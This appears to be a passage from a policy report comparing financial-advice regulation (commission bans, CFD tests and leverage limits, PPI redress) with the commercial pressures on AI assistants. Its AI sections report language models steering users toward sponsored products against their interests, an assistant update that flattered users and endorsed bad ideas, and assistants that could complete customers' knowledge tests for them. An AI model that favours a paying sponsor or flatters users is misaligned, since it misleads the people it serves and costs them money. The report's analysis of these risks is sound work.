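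The industry's account is much more favourable. IRI, a trade body for retirement products, commissioned a survey that found "dramatic changes" in how firms make recommendations (IRI, 2025). The survey relied on self-reports from nine leading companies, which have 60,000 financial professionals between them. It also counted steps taken since 2015, so firms had done some of the work it attributes to the regulation for the earlier rule.

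FINRA's *Reg BI and Form CRS*, part of its 2026 report on examinations, still lists failings such as recommending complex products that do not fit the customer and replacing variable annuities without considering the cost. The list shows that these failings persist but not how common they are. None of these sources measures what customers paid or earned, so the evidence that Regulation Best Interest improved advice is far weaker than the evidence for a fiduciary duty.

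### Commission bans and the advice gap

Banning commission removes the payment, so advisers do not have to resist its influence. The UK banned commission on new investment advice from the end of 2012. The Netherlands banned it for mortgages, life insurance and other complex products from January 2013, and for investment services a year later.

The main objection to banning commission is that it prices small savers out of advice. Suppose it costs an adviser £800 to advise a customer, however much they invest. A 3% commission on £30,000 brings in £900, which covers the cost without the customer seeing a bill. After a ban, the adviser has to charge the £800 directly. The customer would be £100 better off, but many people who accept a charge hidden in a product will not pay an invoice. Commission also helped firms serve people who brought in too little to cover their costs, because an investor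 with £300,000 would have paid £9,000 for the same work.

There is good evidence that UK advisers moved towards richer clients. The Financial Advice Market Review, which the Treasury and the FCA published in 2016, reported that the share of firms asking for a minimum portfolio above £100,000 rose from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. The share of investment products that people bought without advice, and therefore without the protection of the suitability rule, rose from around 40% to around two thirds in three years.

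It is less clear that the ban caused the drop in advice. Barclays closed its branch advice service in January 2011, almost two years before the ban, and in the same month the regulator fined it £7.7 million for mis-selling funds. The reforms also required advisers to hold higher qualifications, which led some to retire. Online platforms were making it cheaper to invest without an adviser. The share of adults who had received advice in the previous year later rose from 6% in 2017 to 8% in 2020, according to FCA surveys. No comparable survey exists from before the ban, so the size of the original drop is unknown.

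The consultancy Europe Economics reviewed the UK reforms for the FCA in 2014 and found that sales of products that had paid high commissions had fallen, and that product charges had dropped by at least the amount of the old commission. Some customers spent much of that saving on advice fees. Most UK advisers now charge a percentage of the client's assets, so they still earn less if a client pays off a mortgage or keeps a company pension. The British Steel transfers took place while the commission ban was in force, and the FCA did not ban most fees that were charged only if a pension transfer went ahead until October 2020.

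The Dutch ban has a better reputation. An evaluation for the finance ministry in 2018 concluded that firms had become less focused on selling products and found little sign that large groups had lost access to advice. But the Netherlands was an easier place to try a ban. Most Dutch employees save for retirement through compulsory workplace schemes, so fewer of them need investment advice. Customers had also turned against insurance-based investments years earlier, after a scandal over hidden charges.

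The claim about small savers is partly right. A commission ban removes a subsidy that some of them relied on, though the advice it paid for was often biased. A government that bans commission needs to replace that advice with some cheaper source of help, and the UK took more than a decade to introduce targeted support.

### How AI assistants earn money

AI assistants could fill part of that gap, because answering one more person costs the provider very little. Whether their advice is less conflicted than a commission-paid broker's depends on how the provider earns its money.

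Subscriptions create the mildest conflict. A provider that charges $20 a month earns the same whether the user buys Fund A, Fund B or nothing. But it still gains from keeping the user subscribed and from using as little computing power as possible on each answer. A human adviser on a flat fee is similarly tempted to do too little work.

An AI company that carries advertisements takes money from businesses that want to sell things to its users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. In January 2026 OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT for US adults on the free and cheapest paid plans, and it began testing them in February. It promised to label them, keep them separate from answers, and let no advertiser influence an answer. It also promised not to show them to minors or near subjects such as health and politics. Google already placed advertisements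 in its search engine's AI answers, though the head of its AI laboratory said in January 2026 that it had no plans to add them to the Gemini app. Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram since December 2025.

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026. It promised that Claude would carry no advertisements or sponsored links and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It also said it would explain its reasons if it changed this policy.

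Purchase commissions come closest to the bank's income from Fund B. In September 2025 OpenAI let US users buy products inside ChatGPT, and merchants paid it a fee for each sale. OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled the checkout that earned OpenAI its fee. OpenAI presented this as a convenience for users, and it may well have been one. The company scaled the feature back in 2026, but the question of whether fees influence rankings will arise with any assistant that shops for users.

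A provider may also gain when people spend more time with its assistant, since longer conversations leave more room for advertisements and make users less likely to switch. OpenAI has said it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. But an assistant can learn to please people even if nobody intends it to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and it partly blamed a training signal based on users' approval. The Indian insurance agents who agreed with mistaken customers were responding to a similar reward.

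These promises are clearer than most banks' statements about commission, but each company wrote its own, can change it, and has strong business reasons to do so. Advertising pays for free access, so a complete ban on it might take the better models away from people who can't afford a subscription. This is a weaker version of the advice-gap argument, because a conversation costs a provider far less than a meeting costs an adviser.

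### Whether payment changes the answers

Experiments show that language models will favour a sponsor when the company deploying them wants them to. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in situations where the user's interest conflicted with the company's. Most of the models sided with the company in many of these cases. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. GPT-5.1 interrupted purchases to bring up sponsored options 94% of the time.

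Such steering also works on people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and colleagues had about 2,000 participants choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. When ordinary search results placed sponsored books higher, 22% of participants chose one, hardly more than by chance. When an assistant was instructed to promote those books, 61% did. Most participants did not notice the steering, and a "sponsored" label made no significant difference. People may guard their retirement savings more carefully than their choice of a free book, although the annuity sales give little reason to expect that.

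Neither experiment shows that ChatGPT's advertisements have changed its answers. The researchers created the conflict of interest themselves, while OpenAI says it keeps advertisers away from the model. The results do show that users depend on the company to maintain that separation, because the models will not reliably protect them if it doesn't.

A drafter could turn that decision into a rule by forbidding any payment that depends on what an assistant recommends, at least for advice on money, health and law. Advertisements next to an answer about running shoes do less harm, and allowing them would keep most of the income that pays for free access.

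Supervisors could check compliance much as Egan and colleagues compared two versions of one annuity. They would submit requests that two products suit about equally well, and have the provider switch which product's maker pays it. If the assistant recommended a product in 50% of 1,000 conversations when its maker paid nothing and in 58% of another 1,000 when its maker paid, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The test would miss a preference that the model had acquired in training, because switching the payment afterwards would not remove it. The rule would therefore also have to stop providers from using sales and advertising revenue as a signal in training their models.

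## Testing knowledge, giving warnings and limiting products

Rules on suitability and commission work by regulating advisers. When a customer buys through an app, nobody recommends anything, so rules have to focus on the customer or the product. Regulators can require firms to test whether customers understand the product, require them to warn those who don't, or limit the harm the product can do. They have tried all three on contracts for difference (CFDs).

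A CFD is a bet on a price. The customer and the firm agree to settle the change in the price of an asset, such as a share, between when the customer opens the contract and when they close it. The customer never owns the share and puts down only a fraction of its value, called the margin. With leverage of 10:1, the driver would put down €1,000 and take the gains and losses on €10,000 of shares. A 4% fall in the share price would cost €400, and a 10% fall would cost the full €1,000. Many firms take the other side of the bet, so they can profit when the customer loses.

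### An appropriateness test, step by step

CFDs are too complex for the execution-only exemption, so an EU firm that sells them without advice must run an appropriateness test. The law does not set the questions or a pass mark, but ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II appropriateness and execution-only requirements* (2022) describe a sound test.

The firm starts by assessing the customer's knowledge and experience. ESMA recommends multiple-choice questions with a right answer instead of self-assessment, plus a "don't know" option to discourage guessing. A good question would be how much the driver loses if the shares fall by 4% at 10:1 leverage. The firm should also ask which products the customer has traded, how recently and how often.

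The firm then scores the answers using its own method, which it must document. Suppose it awards one point for each of five knowledge questions and five experience questions, and the pass mark is six. The driver, who has only held deposits, gets two knowledge questions right and fails. But if the firm also gives two points for watching its webinar and two for trying its practice account, the driver passes with six. A gambler who fully understands leverage but has no savings would also pass, because the test doesn't cover finances.

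A customer who fails the test gets a warning, which should be prominent and say plainly that the product is not appropriate and why. ESMA considers "may not be appropriate" too vague and tells firms not to use the warning to suggest another attempt or an upgrade to professional status. If the customer asks to retake the test, the firm can change the questions, limit the number of attempts or impose a wait, so that nobody learns the answers by trial and error.

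After the warning, the driver may still buy the CFD. ESMA has called it best practice for firms to refuse to sell CFDs to such customers, but MiFID II does not require this, and a firm that refuses loses a sale. ESMA also asks firms to track how many warnings customers override.

EFAMA (2021), the trade body for European fund managers, responded to ESMA's draft guidelines by objecting that most online tests relied on self-assessment and that the law let customers go ahead after failing. ESMA accepted the second point in its final text, but still told firms to balance self-assessment with objective questions.

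### How firms ran the tests

In February 2016 the FCA wrote to CFD firms after reviewing ten of them. Most of the ten ran tests that broke FCA rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Dear CEO letter on client take on review in firms offering CFD products* (2016). Many ignored how often customers had traded, in what amounts or over what period.

The following year the FCA checked 23 firms and reported much the same findings in *CFD firms fail to meet our expectations on appropriateness assessments*. Some firms gave too much credit for seminars and practice accounts. Most didn't properly consider whether someone who had failed the assessment should be allowed to trade. Where applicants could easily click past the warning, a "high proportion" went on to trade. The FCA gave no number and no comparison with firms whose warnings were harder to get past, so the finding doesn't show how many people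 a better warning would have stopped.

Since October 2021, Australia has required firms to define a target market for each product and take reasonable steps to sell only within it. The regulator, ASIC, tested how 48 CFD firms took on clients and found that most of their questionnaires were flawed (*Risky business*, 2026). Some simply asked people to confirm that they were in the target market. Some listed several goals that suited CFD trading and combined all the others into one final answer. Others prompted applicants to change a wrong answer, and ASIC objected that this "doesn't change their circumstances". Firms also collected data on income and savings for money-laundering checks but often did not use it to screen anyone out.

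Under pressure from ASIC, 44 firms improved their questionnaires. Many began rejecting applicants immediately for certain answers, then either barred them permanently or made them wait a long time before reapplying. The firms also drew harder quiz questions from a larger pool and usually allowed no more than two attempts. ASIC's data on clients' losses date from before these changes, so their effect is not yet known.

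These failures are unsurprising because the firm writes and marks the test, and earns money only if it accepts the client. But better tests might not prevent many losses either. In the year to June 2024, 68% of Australian retail clients lost money on CFDs. The figure was 71% for new clients and 68% for existing ones, so experience seems to have helped very little. Of the clients who held the fewest positions, 64% lost money after fees, compared with 76% of those with more than 50 open positions a month. Frequent traders may differ in other ways, but a test that gives points for frequent trading could favour the people most likely to lose.

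### The 2018 limits

ESMA reported in 2018 that, before the EU acted, national supervisors had found that 74% to 89% of retail CFD accounts typically lost money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per investor. From 1 August that year, it limited leverage for retail clients, with lower limits for assets whose prices swing more. The table applies the limits ESMA listed when it renewed them to somebody who stakes €1,000 and has no other money in the account.

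| Asset | Maximum leverage | Loss if the price moves 1% the wrong way | Move at which the firm must step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major currency pairs | 30:1 | €300 | 1.7% |
| Other currency pairs, gold, major share indices | 20:1 | €200 | 2.5% |
| Other commodities and share indices | 10:1 | €100 | 5% |
| Individual shares | 5:1 | €50 | 10% |
| Cryptocurrencies | 2:1 | €20 | 25% |

The last column reflects a second rule, under which firms must start closing a client's positions once the account falls below half the required margin. ESMA also barred firms from letting retail clients lose more than they had in the account and banned bonuses for trading. Firms had to publish the percentage of their own retail accounts that lose money. The measures were temporary, but nearly all EU countries had adopted permanent versions by the time they expired in July 2019.

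The first evidence was mixed, and neither of the two comparisons below can separate the effects of the limits from those of market conditions. In ESMA's *Decision (EU) 2018/1636 of 23 October 2018*, supervisors reported fewer accounts, less trading, fewer forced closures and fewer accounts below zero in August 2018 than in August 2017. But the share of accounts in profit had fallen slightly, which ESMA attributed mainly to the cryptocurrency boom of August 2017. A year after the limits began, Finance Magnates' *Retail Broker Clients Profitability Reloaded* found that client results had improved at 17 of 35 brokers, worsened at nine and stayed the same at nine.

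*The leverage substitution* (Pelster, 2022) used a trading platform's records to compare 28,694 EU customers with 21,002 customers in countries where the new limits did not apply. Average leverage on shares fell from 6.6 to 4.7 among the EU customers and barely changed among the others. The EU customers partly offset this by choosing shares that were about 7% more volatile. The risk of a position is roughly its leverage multiplied by the share's volatility, so it fell by about 24%, compared with the 29% that lower leverage alone would have produced. Returns rose and varied less, except among the customers who had previously used the most leverage, who switched to riskier shares more than the others did.

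Research on a US leverage cap supports the same conclusion. In 2010 the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), capped leverage for households trading currencies. Heimer and Simsek, in *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?*, found that the cap reduced the losses of high-leverage traders by 40% and trading volume by 23%. Heimer and Imas, in *Doing Less with More*, attribute part of the improvement to traders becoming more willing to close losing positions. Traders are reluctant to admit a loss, and borrowing lets them keep a losing position open. A cap had the same effect in a laboratory market.

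The UK's FCA estimated in October 2025 that its protections stop nearly 400,000 people a year from risking more than their original stake, and put the benefit at £267 million to £451 million. This is the regulator's own estimate of what would happen without its rules.

### Australia's results after three years

Australia introduced similar limits on 29 March 2021, and retail clients' losses soon fell sharply. ASIC (2021) reported that 50% of retail accounts lost money in the first three months, compared with a quarterly average of 64% in the year before. The share stayed at about 63% among wholesale clients, the wealthy or expert customers whom the limits do not cover. ASIC (2022) reported that over six months, retail clients' total net losses fell by 91% and the number of accounts with a negative balance fell by 88%.

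The figures for the year to June 2024 look less impressive once the number of clients is taken into account.

| Retail clients, per quarter | Year before the limits | Year to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Active clients | 512,000 | 110,000 |
| Net losses | A$372 million | About A$71 million |
| Net loss per active client | About A$727 | About A$650 |

The last row and the A$71 million come from dividing or subtracting ASIC's published totals, which may treat fees and open positions slightly differently in the two periods. Markets were also unusually turbulent in the year before the limits. Still, most of the lasting drop in losses seems to come from fewer clients, not smaller losses per client. ASIC attributes the decline in clients partly to its limits, partly to foreign clients leaving and partly to high turnover. Foreign clients who left may now be losing the same money with firms in other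 countries.

### Ways around the limits

Some people in the industry think the limits failed for that reason. One argued in Euromoney's *Europe’s retail FX CFD ban ‘ineffective’ before being scrapped* that protection had "completely failed" because traders now got their old leverage from offshore firms, without any of the EU's safeguards. The broker XTB said it lost more than 15% of its active clients immediately after August 2018.

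Pelster notes that traders on internet forums discussed looking for foreign brokers, and ESMA reported that some EU firms marketed a transfer to their own companies outside the EU. The FCA (2022) found British firms doing the same. In 2025 it warned that social media influencers were promoting unregulated offshore firms. Pelster's study cannot measure how many traders moved to offshore firms because it followed only people who traded on the platform both before and after the change.

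But "completely failed" goes too far. Even if every client XTB lost went offshore, the great majority stayed. Tens of thousands of EU customers on Pelster's platform also kept trading under the limits, with less risk. The number of traders who moved offshore is unknown, and so is whether they lost more than they would have at home.

Clients can also avoid the limits without leaving the country by becoming professional or wholesale clients. In Australia the number of active wholesale clients tripled, from about 2,600 to 7,900, in the last quarter before the limits took effect. By 2024 wholesale clients made up only 6% of all CFD clients but accounted for more than 60% of the money lost by clients who ended the year with a loss. Wholesale clients trade larger sums, so the limits would not have prevented all of those losses, but limits that protect 94% of clients can still leave most of the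 losses uncovered.

Firms can also rename the product. ESMA warned in *On identifying derivatives within the scope of the national product intervention measures* (2026) that leveraged contracts sold as "perpetual futures", often on Bitcoin, are likely to count as CFDs. Drafters can prepare for this by defining the product according to how it works instead of what sellers call it.

### Why warnings and disclosure do less

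The US currency market offers a rare comparison of a limit and a warning. *Give ’em Enough Rope?* (Heimer, 2015) compared US households with similar European traders at the same brokerages and found that the US cap on leverage eliminated up to three quarters of the losses per trade. The CFTC also warned about the risks of leverage, but traders ignored the warning. Heimer attributes this to overconfidence, since people who expect to beat the market don't think a warning about the average trader applies to them. CFD firms in the EU now tell customers that most retail accounts lose money, but people still open them.

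Warning people about an adviser's conflict of interest can even leave them worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students guessed how much money was in jars of coins, with advice from other students who had seen the jars up close. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guessers did not know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions, so they guessed less accurately and earned less than those who did not know.

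Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect clients to apply to their advice, or feel that an honest disclosure entitles them to push harder. But Ismayilov and Potters (2013) ran a similar experiment and found that disclosure neither hurt nor helped. In other experiments, advisers who could choose to avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. This research suggests that disclosure is an unreliable way to protect the person who receives it.

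Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or change their minds later.

Under rules that the FCA made in 2022 and extended to cryptocurrencies in October 2023, people making their first high-risk investment with a firm see a warning that they could lose everything, and must then wait at least 24 hours. The FCA tested warnings and interruptions in online experiments before making the rules. Such experiments can show that people understand a risk better, but participants who aren't risking their savings may behave differently from real investors. Firms could supply better evidence by comparing how many applicants return after the wait with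 how many continue when they only see the warning.

Customers have to do the most for a warning to work: read it, believe that it applies to them and give up something they had already decided to do. For a test, they have to answer honestly, and for a delay, they only have to wait. A leverage limit requires nothing of them, so it also protects people who are overconfident or in a hurry. It disadvantages skilled traders who would have used more leverage well, although the wholesale clients' results suggest that there are not many of them.

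### Disclaimers and reminders on AI assistants

Most protection for users of AI assistants currently consists of warnings. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic puzzles and estimation tasks, first alone and then with a language model's advice. They tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that left out the final answer. These measures made people follow wrong advice less often, but generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad, so the benefit of rejecting wrong answers could be cancelled out by rejecting right ones too.

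A warning about a particular answer looks more promising. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had about 400 people answer medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Unlike a fixed line at the bottom of the screen, such a phrase can help people see which answers to doubt, if the assistant uses it mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

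Telling people that they are dealing with a machine, as some laws now require, may not weaken its influence. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written policy arguments that were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or unlabelled. The arguments shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though nearly everybody believed the labels. Somebody who learns that a supposed friend is a chatbot might react more strongly than a reader of policy arguments. But Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that repeated reminders could hurt isolated people who already know they are talking to a chatbot, by making them feel more alone. Their claim does not rest on an experiment, but it is a reason to test such notices before making them compulsory.

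OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. The closest evidence of their likely effect comes from social media. According to internal TikTok documents quoted in a Kentucky lawsuit, a tool that prompted teenagers after an hour reduced their average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107. A prompt that people can dismiss with a tap has the same weakness as the CFD warnings, although chatbot users may respond differently and time spent is a poor measure of harm.

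### When an assistant takes the test

A knowledge test shows what customers know only if they answer it themselves. The driver could photograph the CFD quiz and have an AI assistant supply the answers in seconds. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) reports that several language models passed mock versions of all three levels of the main exam for investment analysts, which is far harder than any account-opening quiz. ASIC's improved questions, which ask applicants to calculate a margin or a loss, would stop people who guess but not those who use an assistant.

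An assistant could also teach the driver how leverage works before the test, which would help. The firm cannot tell from the score whether the assistant did this, so it has to look at what happens afterwards. One Australian firm kept a dashboard, updated every two hours, that compared vulnerable clients' losses with the wealth they had declared. A provider whose assistant trades or pays bills for people could watch for similar signs, such as losses that are large relative to a user's savings, but it would have to monitor users' finances to do so.

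A leverage limit works because it restricts the feature that turns a small mistake into a large loss. An assistant that acts on a user's behalf could have similar limits, such as a cap on how much it can spend or transfer, and a day's wait before it does anything irreversible, like moving a pension. These limits would protect users even if they didn't understand how the assistant fails. Advice about something like a lump on the neck has no such feature to restrict. Refusing to discuss it would be a ban, which could send people to a worse source, so the provider has to improve the answer itself.

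## Supervising, punishing and compensating

A firm that profits from bad advice has little reason to obey these rules unless someone is likely to notice a breach and make the firm pay more than it earned from it. Suppose the driver's bank sold the same unsuitable note to 10,000 customers. A supervisor might find out by inspecting the bank's files, or an employee might report it. Otherwise, the customers would have to discover it themselves and complain.

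In the UK, customers complain to the firm first. If it rejects the complaint or takes more than eight weeks, they can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The service is free for customers, decides complaints on what is fair and reasonable, and can bind the firm. US brokers' contracts usually require customers to take disputes to arbitration, normally in a forum that FINRA runs.

Most complaints arrive long after the sale. The driver would have no reason to complain for three years, and somebody who gives up a good pension at 45 may not notice the damage until retirement. The UK ombudsman can normally take a case up to six years after the sale or three years after the customer should have realised something was wrong, whichever is later. By then the adviser may have left and the bank may have destroyed the file.

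### Fines in Europe

In its 2016 peer review, ESMA found that most European supervisors regarded enforcement as slow, expensive and a last resort. Seven of the 31 took no enforcement action over suitability in 2013 or 2014. Others tended to take strong measures, such as withdrawing a firm's licence, only when the firm also had serious problems elsewhere. Some of the fines in Austria, Greece, Hungary and Slovenia were very low.

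Many supervisors reported few suitability problems, but ESMA was concerned that this was because they had not looked hard. Only four had used mystery shopping to check suitability. Even when shoppers found clear breaches, the supervisor at best followed up with more supervision, so years could pass before a firm was sanctioned.

The Belgian supervisor investigated closely and found possible mis-selling, but it ordered firms to repair their processes instead of fining them. It justified this by saying that its focus on suitability was recent and that the repairs were already a huge investment for firms. Such repairs may help future customers more than a fine would, but the supervisor also didn't name the firms, so past customers had no way of knowing that they might have a claim.

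Fines have risen since then, though perhaps not for unsuitable advice. In 2022, national supervisors imposed 281 sanctions and other measures under MiFID II, with fines of €21.0 million, according to RegAlert's *ESMA Report on MiFID II Sanctions and Measures Imposed in 2022* (2023). ESMA's *Enforcement Snapshot 2024* (2025) reports 294 measures and €44.5 million in fines for 2024. These totals also cover breaches unrelated to advice, such as failures to report trades, and a few large fines can double them. The 2024 total for all of Europe is smaller than FINRA's $57 million fine on Robinhood.

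### US advisers who keep working

The United States has the clearest evidence on what happens to individual advisers after they are caught, because FINRA publishes their disciplinary records. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) studied all 1.2 million people registered as advisers between 2005 and 2015 and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct. They counted only six of the 23 kinds of disclosure as misconduct, including regulatory offences and disputes that ended in the customer's favour. The median settlement was $40,000. The 7% includes fraud and unauthorised trading as well as unsuitable advice, but leaves out advisers whose customers never noticed anything wrong.

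About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found another job in the industry within a year, so out of every 100 offenders, about 50 kept their jobs and another 22 soon joined a different firm. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly a third of advisers with records were repeat offenders, although the working-paper version, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), also gives the share as a quarter.

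Offenders clustered in certain firms. At Oppenheimer, First Allied Securities and one part of Wells Fargo's advice business, more than one adviser in seven had a misconduct record, compared with one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Firms that hired more offenders were also less likely to dismiss people for new misconduct, which made them attractive to anyone likely to offend again. Misconduct was more common at firms with retail customers and in counties with older and less educated residents.

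A stricter duty may do little about such advisers. Egan pointed out in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Service quality in the financial advisory industry* (2024) that these advisers already break a lower standard than the fiduciary one. Publicity looked more promising. In 2016 Egan and his colleagues named the 20 firms with the highest rates of misconduct, and a couple of years later the share of advisers with misconduct records at those firms had fallen from about 12.3% to 11%. The share barely changed at the next 20 firms, which they had not named.

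The 10% reduction in misconduct that *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2024) describes is a fall in the share of staff with a past record of misconduct. A firm can lower that share by dismissing offenders who then find work elsewhere. Firms at the top of a ranking also tend to look less extreme later, so chance may explain part of the drop.

### Payment protection insurance

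The UK's largest mis-selling scandal involved payment protection insurance (PPI), which covered a borrower's repayments on a loan, mortgage or credit card if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. Firms sold as many as 64 million policies, mostly between 1990 and 2010.

Customers usually encountered the product while applying for a loan, when their attention was on the loan. Some staff implied that the loan depended on buying the policy, and others added it to the quote without asking. Many policies excluded people who were self-employed or already ill, and staff often failed to check whether customers were eligible. A retired borrower like the driver could have paid for unemployment cover they could never claim on.

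On personal loans, lenders often charged the whole premium at the start and added it to the debt. On a five-year loan at 8% interest, a £2,000 premium would cost the customer about £2,430. Insurers paid out only around a fifth of premiums in claims, and much of the rest went to lenders as commission. As with investments, nobody had to judge whether the policy suited the customer unless the lender recommended it.

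The Financial Services Authority began regulating insurance sales in January 2005. The charity Citizens Advice published its evidence that September in *Protection Racket*, and the regulator soon found similar problems in its own reviews. From 2006 it fined a series of firms, most of them less than £1 million.

The largest of these early fines was £7 million, for Alliance & Leicester in October 2008. The bank had sold about 210,000 policies with personal loans in three years, at an average price of £1,265, and had trained its staff to pressure customers who questioned the insurance. Customers had agreed to pay about £266 million in total, and the fine was less than 3% of that. Not all of that money was profit or came from bad sales, but so small a fine would have given rivals little reason to think PPI was a bad business. Lenders stopped selling single-premium policies with unsecured loans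 only in 2009, when the regulator pressed them to.

Complaints, meanwhile, kept growing.

| Year to March | New PPI complaints to the ombudsman |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 1,800 |
| 2009 | 31,000 |
| 2011 | 105,000 |
| 2013 | 379,000 |
| 2014 | 400,000 |

Most of the selling had ended before complaints peaked, so the later rise came from people across the country learning about old sales, often from claims management companies' advertisements and phone calls. Because of this delay between sale and discovery, somebody who bought a policy in 1998 may have waited 15 years for a refund.

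In August 2010 the Financial Services Authority set out how firms should reassess past sales, and said they should consider contacting customers who had not complained. The banks' trade association challenged this in court and lost in April 2011. Within weeks Lloyds set aside £3.2 billion, and other banks followed. The FCA set a deadline of 29 August 2019 for new complaints. Between January 2011 and December 2019, firms paid customers £38.3 billion. Lloyds' bill alone came to almost £22 billion.

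### When a breach pays

The early PPI fines failed because banks could expect to lose less in fines than they earned from mis-selling. Suppose the driver's bank earns €1,200 on each of its 10,000 unsuitable notes, or €12 million. The supervisor has a 10% chance of finding out, and would then fine the bank €20 million. Although the fine exceeds the profit, the expected penalty is only 10% of €20 million, or €2 million. To make the breach unprofitable on average, the fine would have to exceed €120 million.

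Compensation raises the cost. Suppose each customer has lost €5,000.

| Chance of discovery | What the bank then pays | Expected cost | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fine of €20m | €2m | €10m gain |
| 10% | Fine, plus redress to the half who complain (€25m) | €4.5m | €7.5m gain |
| 10% | Fine, plus redress to everyone (€50m) | €7m | €5m gain |
| 20% | Fine, plus redress to everyone | €14m | €2m loss |

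The last row is the only one in which the bank does better by following the rules. Doubling the chance of discovery adds €7 million to the expected cost of breaking them. The supervisor would have to raise the fine from €20 million to €90 million to add the same amount at the old chance of discovery.

Delay weakens the deterrent. If the bank pays eight years after the sales and discounts future costs at 8% a year, the €14 million is worth only about €7.6 million at the time of the sales, and the breach is profitable again. The manager who approved the notes may pay nothing, since managers change jobs and the bank's later shareholders bear the cost.

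Real banks also fear for their reputation and their licence, and many employees would refuse to sell a product they knew was wrong for the customer. But the calculation still explains why a supervisor that rarely checks can't make up for it with ordinary fines. Paying whistleblowers is one way to make discovery more likely. The SEC gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million.

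### What compensation achieves

A customer who won a PPI complaint usually got back the premiums and the interest charged on them, plus 8% a year for the time they had been without the money. A fine, by contrast, gives the customer nothing. PPI redress reached millions of people who would never have gone to court, largely because complaining was free.

Customers lost much of this compensation to claims management companies, which often took a quarter or more of a payment for work that customers could have done themselves. The National Audit Office estimated that these companies had earned between £3.8 billion and £5 billion from payment protection insurance (PPI) by November 2015. If a supervisor made firms contact every affected customer, claims companies would get much less business, although firms would then have to search old and incomplete records.

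The evidence that redress improves later conduct is weaker. Hardly anyone in 2005 expected redress to reach £38.3 billion, so the prospect of paying it could have done little to deter mis-selling at the time. Shareholders also bore most of the cost. In 2012 Lloyds took back about £1.5 million in bonuses from 13 current and former executives, a tiny fraction of what the bank paid customers.

The payouts also didn't deter lenders from using hidden commission. Years after PPI refunds began, some car finance lenders still let dealers set a customer's interest rate and paid them more for a higher one. The FCA did not ban this until January 2021, and in October 2025 it proposed a compensation scheme for those customers too. This is only one case, and many firms probably became more careful after PPI, in some cases by refusing to advise ordinary savers at all.

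### The complaint about hindsight

Firms object that regulators and courts judge old sales by new standards. In the 2011 case, the banks argued that they had followed the detailed rules on selling insurance, and that the regulator was now holding them to broad principles, such as treating customers fairly, that required more. The judge ruled that the principles had applied all along and that firms had duties beyond the detailed rules.

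The banks' argument is weak for the worst PPI sales, because no reasonable reading of the rules in 2005 allowed a bank to recommend unemployment cover to a retired person. It is much stronger in the case of Susan Plevin, who borrowed £34,000 and paid £5,780 for PPI. Nobody told her that 71.8% of the premium was commission. The rules at the time did not require anyone to tell her, but the Supreme Court decided in 2014 that the failure to do so had made her relationship with the lender unfair. The FCA then opened the way for more complaints about undisclosed commission, generally where it exceeded half the premium.

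Plevin deserved to be told, and the lender had strong reasons not to tell her. Still, a firm cannot price a risk that depends on how a court will judge its conduct in ten years, and it may respond by dropping customers who bring in little money. A drafter can reduce this problem by publishing examples of unacceptable conduct early and adding new ones as they appear. Some of the problem would remain, because a list complete enough to give firms certainty would also show them which unacceptable practices they could still use without penalty.

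### Who would catch a bad assistant

Users of AI assistants have no ombudsman to turn to when bad advice costs them money, though nearly a third of the young investors in the FCA's survey expected compensation. In the United States, the most likely supervisor is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

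The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it doesn't have to wait for a law on chatbots. But a subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean the FTC has found wrongdoing. This investigation also began after serious incidents, not as a routine check of what assistants tell people about symptoms or leases. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its quickest way of getting refunds for consumers. It usually gets an order against the company, then seeks penalties if the company breaks it. A company's first mistake may therefore cost it little, as in the first row of the table.

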